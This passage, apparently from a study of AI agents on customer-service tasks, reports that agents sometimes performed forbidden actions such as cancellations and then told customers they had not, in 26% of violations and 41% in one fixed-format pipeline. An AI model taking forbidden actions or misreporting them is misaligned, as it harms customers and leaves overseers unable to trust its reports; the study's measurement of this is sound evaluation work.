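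One kind of false report in the study was easier to trace to the harness. Agents sometimes carried out a forbidden action and then told the customer that they had not. Two judges agreed that this happened in 26% of all rule violations, and in 41% of those in the fixed pipeline. In that pipeline, the model wrote a single reply, with its list of actions first and its message to the customer second. In several cases, it corrected its date error in the message and told the customer that the cancellation was impossible, but the cancellation was already in the list, so the harness carried it out. The customer's scripted follow-up may have encouraged such denials, so the percentages are approximate. A company that uses the same reply format should check for this problem whichever model it runs.
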